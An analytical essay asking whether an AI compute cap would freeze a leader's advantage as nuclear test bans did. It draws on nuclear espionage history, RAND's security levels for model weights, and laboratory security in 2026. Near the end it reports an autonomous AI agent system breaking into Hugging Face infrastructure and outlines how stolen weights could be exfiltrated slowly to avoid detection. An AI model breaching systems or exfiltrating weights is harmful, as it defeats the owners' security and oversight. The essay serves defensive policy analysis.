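# Stolen, leaked and published AI models: where the comparison between compute caps and nuclear test bans breaks down

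## Nuclear test bans, compute caps and the claim that both freeze a lead

A nuclear test ban is an agreement among states not to set off nuclear explosions, whether to test new weapons or to study the effects of explosions. A compute cap would be a similar agreement among states that nobody may train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. No states have agreed to one yet. Advocates of caps often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, for instance, Scher (2025) counted the American and Soviet limits on testing among the reasons to think a treaty on AI is feasible.

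The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing only after each had run hundreds of tests and kept the measurements, while states that started later had to stop with far fewer. If a compute cap works the same way, the state whose developers have the best models when it begins (in 2026, the United States) would keep its advantage for as long as the cap lasts, and China, which is second, would give up its chance to catch up by signing.

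But a trained AI model is a computer file. Someone can steal, leak or publish it, or train another model to imitate its answers. How much this matters depends on what the nuclear test bans froze.

### Three treaties

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions stayed legal, and the two superpowers continued testing there. By the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, 683 of the 1,030 American tests and 494 of the 715 Soviet tests took place after 1963.

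In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Of the three treaties, it is the most like a compute cap, since it limited the size of a single event and allowed smaller ones. Such limits tend to cause disputes about measurement. The treaty stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk.

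The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, of any size, anywhere. Negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, the UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996, and states began to sign on 24 September. Six states had tested by then, in very unequal numbers. These are the Arms Control Association's figures:

| State | First test | Last test before signature opened | Tests by September 1996 |
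|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | September 1992 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | August 1949 | October 1990 | 715 |
| France | February 1960 | January 1996 | 210 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1991 | 45 |
| China | October 1964 | July 1996 | 45 |
| India | May 1974 | May 1974 | 1 |

Other counts differ a little. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 1,032 US tests, the US Department of Energy counts 1,054 by including the joint tests with Britain, and some American writers count 47 Chinese tests. On any of these counts, the United States had tested more than twenty times as often as China. Britain's 45 tests probably understate what British designers knew, because from 1962 on Britain ran all its tests jointly with the United States in Nevada.

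### What old test data is good for

A warhead's explosives and metals change as it ages, and the replacement parts factories make are not quite the same as the originals. Since 1992, American weapons scientists have had to judge without nuclear tests whether the warheads would still work.

US weapons scientists assess old warheads without exploding them, a method called stockpile stewardship. This account follows *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), by George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Scientists inspect stored warheads and measure how the materials have changed. They run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as X-raying the core of a weapon as it implodes, and put the results into computer simulations of the whole device. They also need records of past tests, because they check the simulations by running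 them on warheads that the United States did explode and comparing the results with those records. Today's codes can match the test history of broad categories of warhead at once, often without much retuning for each. Passing this check gives designers some reason to trust a code when they apply it to an old warhead that nobody will ever explode. Finally, they compare the remaining uncertainty with the design's margin against failure. The laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces report every year on whether a real test has become necessary, and for three decades they have found that it has not.

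A state with no test records can buy computers and hire physicists, but it can't check its simulations against real explosions. Miller gives an example from Livermore, where scientists simulating past tests from the 1960s on found that the explosions seemed to violate the conservation of energy. It took them decades to solve the puzzle with better theory, simulation and experiment, and they could not have discovered it without records of the explosions.

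Miller also writes that the method is valid as long as changes to a weapon stay well grounded in designs the country has already tested. Old test data therefore lets a state maintain its existing weapons and make modest changes to them, but not develop a new kind of weapon. In that sense, the ban restricts the leading state too.

Some specialists think even this claims too much. The dissenters in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argue that nobody has shown that stewardship can replace nuclear tests as a source of confidence. Miller himself told Congress in March 1992 that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. The leader is comfortable under the ban in large part because of the thirty years of expensive work that followed, during which the supercomputers became about ten million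 times as fast.

The advantage is also not proportional to the number of tests. *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (Kulacki, 2025) points out that each further explosion teaches less than the one before, so 1,030 tests are not worth 23 times as much as 45. The quality of the measurements matters too. A former American diplomat who visited the Soviet test site in 1988 saw a shaft about three feet wide, while American shafts were typically nine to eleven feet wide, which left far more room for instruments. According to the US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an expert panel concluded in 2002 that Russia and China could both get useful results from small hidden tests, while states with less experience would be much less likely to conceal a significant one. The most important gap in the table above may therefore be between China's 45 tests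 and India's one.

### What the latecomers said and did

China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished the text of the partial test ban in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Six days later, the Chinese government proposed that all countries, nuclear and non-nuclear, prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely, and that heads of government meet to discuss how (Peking Review, 1963). On 16 October 1964, the day of China's first test, the Chinese government (1964) called the treaty "a big fraud" that tried to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly and tie everyone else's hands.

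It then went on testing in the open air, as did France. Both had stayed outside the treaty, and a freeze binds only those who join it. The Acronym Institute's yearly figures show 46 French atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974 and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980.

By the 1990s France and China were both willing to join a test ban, but each wanted to finish testing first. France had observed a moratorium since April 1992, but in June 1995 its president announced a new series of tests. It exploded five devices that year and a sixth, its last, on 27 January 1996. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996 while its diplomats negotiated the ban. In the statement announcing the test of 8 June 1996, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1996) also declared that China favoured a comprehensive ban. Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that France and China conducted all twelve nuclear explosions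 during the negotiations, and that the announcements strained the talks.

China ran its last tests because its existing warheads were too big and heavy for the road-mobile missile it planned to rely on. Kulacki reports that these tests helped designers perfect a smaller warhead. China conducted the final test on 29 July 1996, then signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, right after the United States.

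China signed the treaty, but in 2002 Kulacki heard a scientist who had played a key role in the Chinese testing programme tell colleagues in Beijing that the two superpowers had wanted the ban in order to lock in their advantage over China. American supporters of the treaty use nearly the same words. In Stanford FSI's *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing*, the former diplomat who saw the Soviet shaft says that the moratorium and the treaty would seem to "lock in an area of U.S. advantage". A 2009 Carnegie Endowment commentary quotes Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as saying that the most important reason to ratify was "to stop other countries from improving their arsenals". These Americans were trying to persuade a sceptical Senate, so they had a motive to play up the advantage. Still, the Chinese scientist described the treaty the same way, so the description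 is probably about right.

India, which had conducted a single test, rejected the treaty. Its negotiator in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, said the emerging treaty seemed "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear weapons states" than by the needs of disarmament, as Green Left's *India blamed, but US continues nuclear proliferation* reported at the time. Outlook India explained that India wanted the drafters to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory experiments and computer simulation. Old test data gives its owner an advantage in both. The five recognised nuclear powers kept the word and turned down India's demand for disarmament by a fixed date.

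In June 1996 India announced that it would not accept the treaty text. On 28 June negotiators added a clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on a group of states including India. The Indian government called the clause unacceptable and blamed the failure to reach consensus on the nuclear states' wish to keep their "nuclear hegemony". India blocked the text in Geneva on 20 August. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its own nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). India gave his accusation some support when it tested again in May 1998. But a state can want the bomb and still be right that a treaty favours those who already have it.

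The contrast between China and India suggests that a follower a few tests short of what it needs will hurry to finish them and then sign, while one that is far short will stay out. A compute cap announced well in advance would probably cause a similar rush of large training runs before it takes effect.

### The ban in late 2026

The CTBT has not entered into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) gives 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) gives 179 ratifications. But entry into force requires ratification by every state on a fixed list, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Among the nine, the United States and China signed but never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. In practice, testing is restrained by voluntary moratoria. Since 1998 only North Korea has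 openly tested, most recently in September 2017.

The moratoria are under strain. On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with others. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests then being prepared would involve no nuclear explosions, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. In early 2026 the American government accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The alleged yield was equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive, according to Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*. China denies the accusation, and the seismic records are inconclusive. Russia's foreign ministry said in September that its own moratorium continued, but in November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would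 respond, as Moscow 24 reported in *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026). But the United States and China have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

In The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*, Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that an "asymmetry in test data" has annoyed officials in Beijing and that China would gain the most from new tests. If she is right, the ban has held China back more than it has the United States, which is further evidence that it freezes a lead.

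### What a compute cap would limit

The kind of AI model at issue is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them. Training sets the weights. A computer has the model guess what comes next in a piece of text, measures the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model is stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run it.

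The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into producing a model; inference compute is what it takes to run the finished one. For standard designs there is a handy rule of thumb. With *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text (a token is a word or a fragment of one),

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, and inference compute ≈ 2 × *N* for each token read or written.

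Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Running it takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same amount of compute would generate about five trillion tokens. This is why the file containing the weights is worth so much to someone who did not pay for the training.

A compute cap limits how much compute can be used to train any one model. One draft treaty initially sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level the leading developers passed years ago. Developers training models below that limit but above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety and security rules. If a high-end AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a thousand chips would take a month to perform 10²⁴ operations.

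Drafters of compute caps choose to limit compute for much the same reason that diplomats chose to limit nuclear explosions, which is that outsiders have some hope of detecting it. Seismometers on other continents can pick up a large explosion, and a large training run needs a building full of chips. Scher notes that each chip draws about as much power as a home, and he estimates that about three factories in the world make the chips' crucial part.

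How a cap treats existing models matters even more than its compute threshold. Scher describes a version that bans large training runs but lets owners keep running finished models, which he says suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous one. Such a cap resembles a test ban, under which states keep their arsenals and records but stop adding to them. The draft with the 10²⁴ figure also bans possessing or using any model above that threshold, which is closer to disarmament, or to what China proposed in 1963. A leader that actually gave up its larger models would have almost no lead in models left to freeze, though it would keep its chips and engineers.

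### The freeze argument

The charge that a cap on training would freeze the leader's advantage needs four premises:

1. The leader already holds what the cap forbids others to make.
2. Others cannot reach it another way.
3. What the leader holds does not pass to others.
4. Nothing in the deal compensates them.

The CTBT came close to satisfying all four premises, at least for a state in India's position. The nuclear powers held the data, simulation without data was a poor substitute for testing, and the treaty did not oblige anyone to share. Spies had carried nuclear secrets across borders before, so even here the third premise needs some qualification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least compensated states that gave up the bomb by offering them civil nuclear power. In 1996 India asked for a date for disarmament and did not get one.

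For AI, two of the premises depend largely on how negotiators write the agreement. If they set the cap above anything trained so far, the leader has nothing that the cap forbids, and a follower may lawfully build up to the same ceiling. If they set it below the best existing models and let the owners keep running them, the first premise holds in full. Negotiators can also bargain over compensation. The draft treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, though so far it amounts to a promise to cooperate.

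Most of what follows concerns the other two premises, that a follower has no other route to the leader's capability and that a trained model stays with those who trained it. Both depend on the technology and on the people who guard it, so a clause in a treaty cannot simply make them true. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. The draft treaty therefore provides for yearly reviews of its limits, and the plan that Scher presents would restrict AI research itself, because progress would otherwise continue under the cap. Weights are also far easier to use than nuclear test records, because a state that obtains the weights of a leading model needs only chips to run it, while one that obtained American test data would still need plutonium, factories and missiles.

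## How long nuclear design secrets lasted

Much of the leading nuclear powers' knowledge of bomb design spread to other countries, but the claim that test bans froze their lead assumes that it didn't. A spy sent Moscow a description of the atomic bomb before the United States exploded the first one, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union still needed much more time to use the information than to steal it.

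### The Soviet copy

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs met a courier in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and handed over a written description of the atomic bomb with a detailed diagram, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Fuchs was a refugee physicist from Germany who had come to America with a British team and was helping to design the bomb at nearby Los Alamos. In July, the United States tested the design he had described, and in August it dropped a bomb of the same kind on Nagasaki.

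Later that year the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few colleagues he trusted. They were already working on their own design, but they thought it safer to copy one that had worked. Although Stalin gave the project top priority, it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The Soviets tested the copy successfully in August 1949. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans.

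History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that spies saved the Soviet bomb project six months to two years, and the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque cites an estimate of one to two years. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told a visiting film-maker that the spies saved one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves.

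Scientists like Flerov had a reason to understate the spies' contribution, and retired intelligence officers had a reason to overstate it. The two groups argued publicly about it in the 1990s, and the scientists published the secret record to defend themselves. Even the scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid unproductive approaches. Frank Close, who wrote a book about Fuchs, calls him "the most dangerous spy in history", according to Physics World. Still, none of these estimates exceeds two years. A modest effect also fits the 1946 forecast by American intelligence analysts that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet test came a few months before that period began.

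About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which was better for Britain than having stolen papers. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating the work. Fuchs, whom nobody yet suspected, remembered the most. The project began in 1947 and the first British test followed in October 1952, so this copy, too, took longer than the original. An early plan for Britain's atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them were working on the weapon. Some of the delay arose because other parts of the British state refused to release skilled people and the country had less to spend on plutonium,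 rather than from a lack of know-how.

### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs also told Moscow what he knew about the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining atomic nuclei and can be many times as powerful as an atomic bomb. What he knew was out of date before long. American designers found the approach that worked in early 1951, a year after the British authorities arrested him. MacKenzie gives these dates for the first tests:

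| State | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |

Dating the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953 is generous, because the device tested that year worked differently from later hydrogen bombs. Even so, Britain and China both moved from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had, and only France was slower.

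One reason is that the United States lost time to doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. After 1952 everyone knew that it was, because no state can hide an explosion that large. Knowing that a task is possible makes it much easier to justify spending money on it. Many people in France had likewise thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb, until Britain did.

China's case also shows how grudgingly allies shared. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but later broke its promise. Chinese scientists remembered the two Soviet weapon designers sent to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers went home in 1960, they left behind shredded papers, which the Chinese pieced together and found useful. China tested its first bomb four years later, and its hydrogen bomb less than three years after that.

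### Three physicists and the open literature

By the mid-1960s, American weapons scientists were wondering whether a new nuclear state would need spies. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which preceded the Livermore laboratory, ran the Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. These details come from the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

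The organisers worried that even an expert's facial expression could give something away, so they kept the three apart from the rest of the laboratory and had them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, the three's design would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb if someone had built and tested it. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

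Nobody built the device, so its force was estimated only by calculation. The three also never had to obtain, cast or machine plutonium. The experiment is good evidence that by 1967 an able newcomer could work out a basic design without stealing anything, but much weaker evidence that a poor country could make the bomb. Britain, which had far better information than the three, needed thousands of people to make its own.

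### The quarrel over the W88

Modern warheads are harder to design than the bombs of 1945 because they have to be small and light as well as powerful. The W88, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles, is one of the most advanced. In 1999 Americans argued publicly about whether China had stolen its design.

A select committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, made the accusation in the *Cox Report* (1999). Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, and a declassified version appeared on 25 May. The committee claimed that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile. It said the thefts had saved China years of effort and given it design information "on a par with our own".

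The public evidence on the W88 warhead was thin. In 1995 a Chinese source approached the CIA unprompted and gave it a secret Chinese document containing some classified information about the warhead. The Arms Control Association pointed out that nobody could say whether China had any blueprints.

A group from the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories had meanwhile reviewed the classified evidence, and a panel of outside experts had checked its work and agreed with it. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), released on 21 April, reported that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which had "probably accelerated" its programme by letting it concentrate on promising approaches and skip poor ones. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks and its own research, and the group could not determine how much each source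 had contributed. The group saw no resulting modernisation of China's deployed strategic forces.

In December four specialists published a longer critique through Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). W. K. H. Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on warheads. He complained that the committee never separated what China might have stolen from what anyone could read in a library. He also doubted that the stolen information was much use without nuclear tests, which China had promised to give up when it signed the test ban treaty in 1996. He thought no responsible designer would put a new warhead into service based on someone else's partial description. Stolen computer codes would not solve this problem, because they contain many values that their owners fitted to measurements of particular weapons. He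 concluded that the best way to keep China from using American secrets was to bring the treaty into force.

The dates weaken this argument. China was free to test until the summer of 1996, and the information in the walk-in's document had reached China by 1995. Panofsky writes that China had tested a warhead built on possibly similar principles several years earlier, though it was larger than the W88 and not a copy of it. If stolen information did help with that warhead, the ban came too late to stop China from checking the result. The ban could still stop China from testing anything it had not yet tried.

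The intelligence agencies' finding is probably the best guide to the rest of the dispute, since the people who wrote it had seen the secret evidence and claimed less than the committee did. It also matches what the Soviet scientists said about Fuchs. In both cases the main benefit was that designers wasted less time on ideas that would have failed.

### From China to Pakistan to Libya

China collected nuclear designs and, according to American officials, also gave Pakistan the plans for an atomic bomb. The bomb was reportedly a missile warhead that China had exploded in a 1966 test. One American official reportedly remarked that having the cookbook doesn't mean you can bake the cake at the first attempt. According to MacKenzie, the Pakistanis needed several years to master the technology even with a proven design.

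The plans later reached Libya. A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. When Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 and 2004, American officials found and removed Chinese-language warhead documents, The Washington Times (2008) reported. The papers included dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* quotes an article in which David Albright and Corey Hinderstein judge that Pakistan received this information in China in the early 1980s and that the note-takers appear to have worked for Khan.

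The documents contained most of the information needed to assemble a bomb, provided the builder had the nuclear material. Libya didn't have the material, had made little progress towards any nuclear weapon, and owned no missile that could have carried a bomb of this design.

In 2004 the Swiss authorities seized encrypted computer files from the Tinners, a family who had worked with Khan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), the files included designs for warheads that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one in the Libyan design and would have suited the missiles of Iran and North Korea. Pakistani officials had insisted that Khan never sold their country's designs. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier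 use and dissemination" (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat). Anyone who had the files could have copied them, and inspectors cannot prove that they found every copy.

By then the older warhead designs were no longer secret. One that China had tested in the 1960s had passed through at least two other countries.

### What a blueprint leaves out

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered an explanation for why states took so long to build bombs from designs they already had. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn from one another and through practice.

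The two sociologists base their argument partly on how badly the first bomb-makers underestimated the job. They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer, even one with a good background in physics, needs about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Another interviewee said the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

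Iraq started a weapons programme in the mid-1970s, searched the open literature thoroughly, acquired relevant computer programs and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and one assessment attributed this to its "lack of skilled personnel". This suggests that information and equipment were not enough without skilled people, but Iraq was also short of nuclear material because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

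If designing nuclear weapons takes this kind of skill, a country can lose the ability to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after two generations without weapons design, people would have to reinvent the bomb even if they had all the documents. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) builds on this idea by treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

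A test ban could start the same process in a country that keeps its weapons. During a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, American designers increasingly trusted their computer programs, especially as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, a test explosion showed that the programs had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on some warheads. In 1993, during another pause, a participant in a Los Alamos meeting predicted that far too many people would be willing to certify new or modified weapons "based on very little data, or maybe no data".

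There are good reasons to discount some of this. Many weapons designers opposed a test ban, and saying that their craft needed constant practice helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit skill. But most of the designers they interviewed had worked on advanced warheads, which leave little room for error. Simpler, heavier weapons leave more, and the three physicists at Livermore produced a plausible design of that type with no apprenticeship.

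The record of first tests also fits the theory poorly. If builders could learn the craft only from other builders, many first attempts should have failed, yet as far as the two sociologists could tell, every foreign programme's first test had succeeded. Livermore, which had full access to Los Alamos's documents, failed in its first two tests in 1953, but it was deliberately trying a new approach, so its failures are weak evidence about copying. The length of most programmes is also weak evidence for the theory, because it includes the years that states spent producing uranium or plutonium. A country's engineers can also learn much of what they need without bomb-makers, in the nuclear power industry or from work on conventional weapons.

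The fear that scientists would lose their skill under a test ban has not visibly come true so far. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the American laboratories recruited and trained a new generation of scientists without nuclear tests. Senior managers there still say that the reliability of the weapons rests on expert judgement, and nobody will know how good that judgement is until someone tests again. On balance, the argument about tacit skill looks strong for compact modern warheads and fairly weak for crude ones.

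### What a thief still lacked

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs to build a bomb besides the will to do it, including enriched uranium or plutonium, several kinds of specialist, institutions able to run a very large construction project, and a place to test. A stolen design supplies none of these. Most of them fall under three barriers: fissile material, skill, and proof that the weapon works.

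Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Producing it has usually cost far more than designing the weapon. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000, and a weapon design was of little use to Libya, which had no industry for producing fissile material. Lack of skill was a smaller obstacle, since every state that kept trying with enough money and people seems to have overcome it eventually, though Britain and Pakistan took years to do so.

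A thief with a stolen warhead design still needs proof that a bomb built from it will work. The design may be incomplete, or its owner may have planted errors in it. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, gave this warning about stolen computer codes. Local factories will also make some parts a little differently from the originals. The only conclusive check on a copied warhead is to explode one, whereas someone who copies an AI model can run it to see whether it works.

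A stolen design was less useful under a test ban because the ban forbade testing it. China could at least compare a stolen idea with the results of its own past tests, but a country new to nuclear weapons had none.

The test ban matters much less for crude weapons. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing a bomb of that type, and South Africa built nuclear weapons without ever acknowledging a test. The ban also didn't stop Pakistan, which had developed its warheads from a design that China had already tested. Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and carried out its own nuclear tests in May 1998.

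## Stolen and leaked weights

Stealing an AI model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. According to figures collected by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, OpenAI spent a reported $78 million training GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

News reports use "leak", "breach" and "theft" loosely for four different events, and only two of them put the weights in someone else's hands.

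| Event | What the outsider gets | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret theft of weights | A working copy for one party | Very little, and the owner may never find out |
| Public leak of weights | A working copy for anyone who downloads it | Ask websites to remove the file, though private copies survive |
| Unauthorised use | Answers from a model on the owner's computers | Cut off access |
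| Theft of code or trade secrets | Knowledge that helps in building or running models | Sue, prosecute, move on to newer methods |

A rival that obtains a model's weights has a model that a cap on training would stop it from making itself. If the rival only uses the model through an account without permission, it loses access when the owner closes the account, though it may have saved enough answers to train an imitation.

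Methods are easier to steal than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how isn't stored in a single file, and that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can give some of it away. But a thief who steals methods still has to train a model with them, and a compute cap limits how large that model can be.

### RAND's five security levels

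RAND studied the weights, rather than everything else a developer might lose, for two reasons. The weights are the product of all the money, data and skill that went into training. They also fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing when someone moves them, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's general design and leave with it undetected.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 routes by which an attacker could gain access to the weights. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting faulty software or misusing an employee's login. Others involve suppliers, physical break-ins, or bribing or blackmailing staff. For each route, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation by a given type of attacker would succeed against an average technology company. They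 judged eight routes feasible only for the two most capable types, which are essentially states.

From this RAND derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login controls and access records |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
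| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to any outside network |

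Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A developer can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers such as a state that wants a rival's best model. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The requirements for levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed guesses. If they are wrong, they are probably too lenient, because nobody can design defences against methods that intelligence agencies have kept secret.

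### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown techniques out of scope, and says no frontier developer can currently stop them. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Six have caveats that Anthropic removed from the public version.

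Anthropic can't observe its competitors' internal practices, but Google DeepMind's published targets suggest the same. Its April 2026 framework raised the security standard for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new standard as RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

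Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows an exception even to this standard, accepting a lower level of security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company reasons that guarding one model does society little good while an equally dangerous one is unguarded elsewhere. This is true as far as it goes, but if every developer reasons this way, the most careless one sets the standard, and a thief can choose whichever of several similar models is easiest to steal.

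An outside estimate is slightly higher. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and getting solidly into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Nobody seems to place any laboratory at level 5, though RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a design in August 2026 for buildings that would meet it.

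For now, Anthropic only says it intends to go further. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company's policy recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry. thezvi's later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's plan for "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers.

The company also expects the job to get harder. It keeps adding data centres run by different providers, some of them better protected than others. As developers close off the easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. And AI is helping attackers faster than defenders are improving. In July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). RAND's estimates of what criminals can do predate such attacks, so they may already be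 too low.

### How fast a copy can leave

The size of the file is one of the defender's few natural advantages. In January 2026 Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argued that it is a smaller advantage than it looks. Their scenario starts with an intruder who is already inside the system and can read the weights, but who has to send them out over the network slowly enough to escape notice. The time this takes is simple to calculate:

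days needed = size of the compressed file ÷ amount the thief can send out per day.

If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

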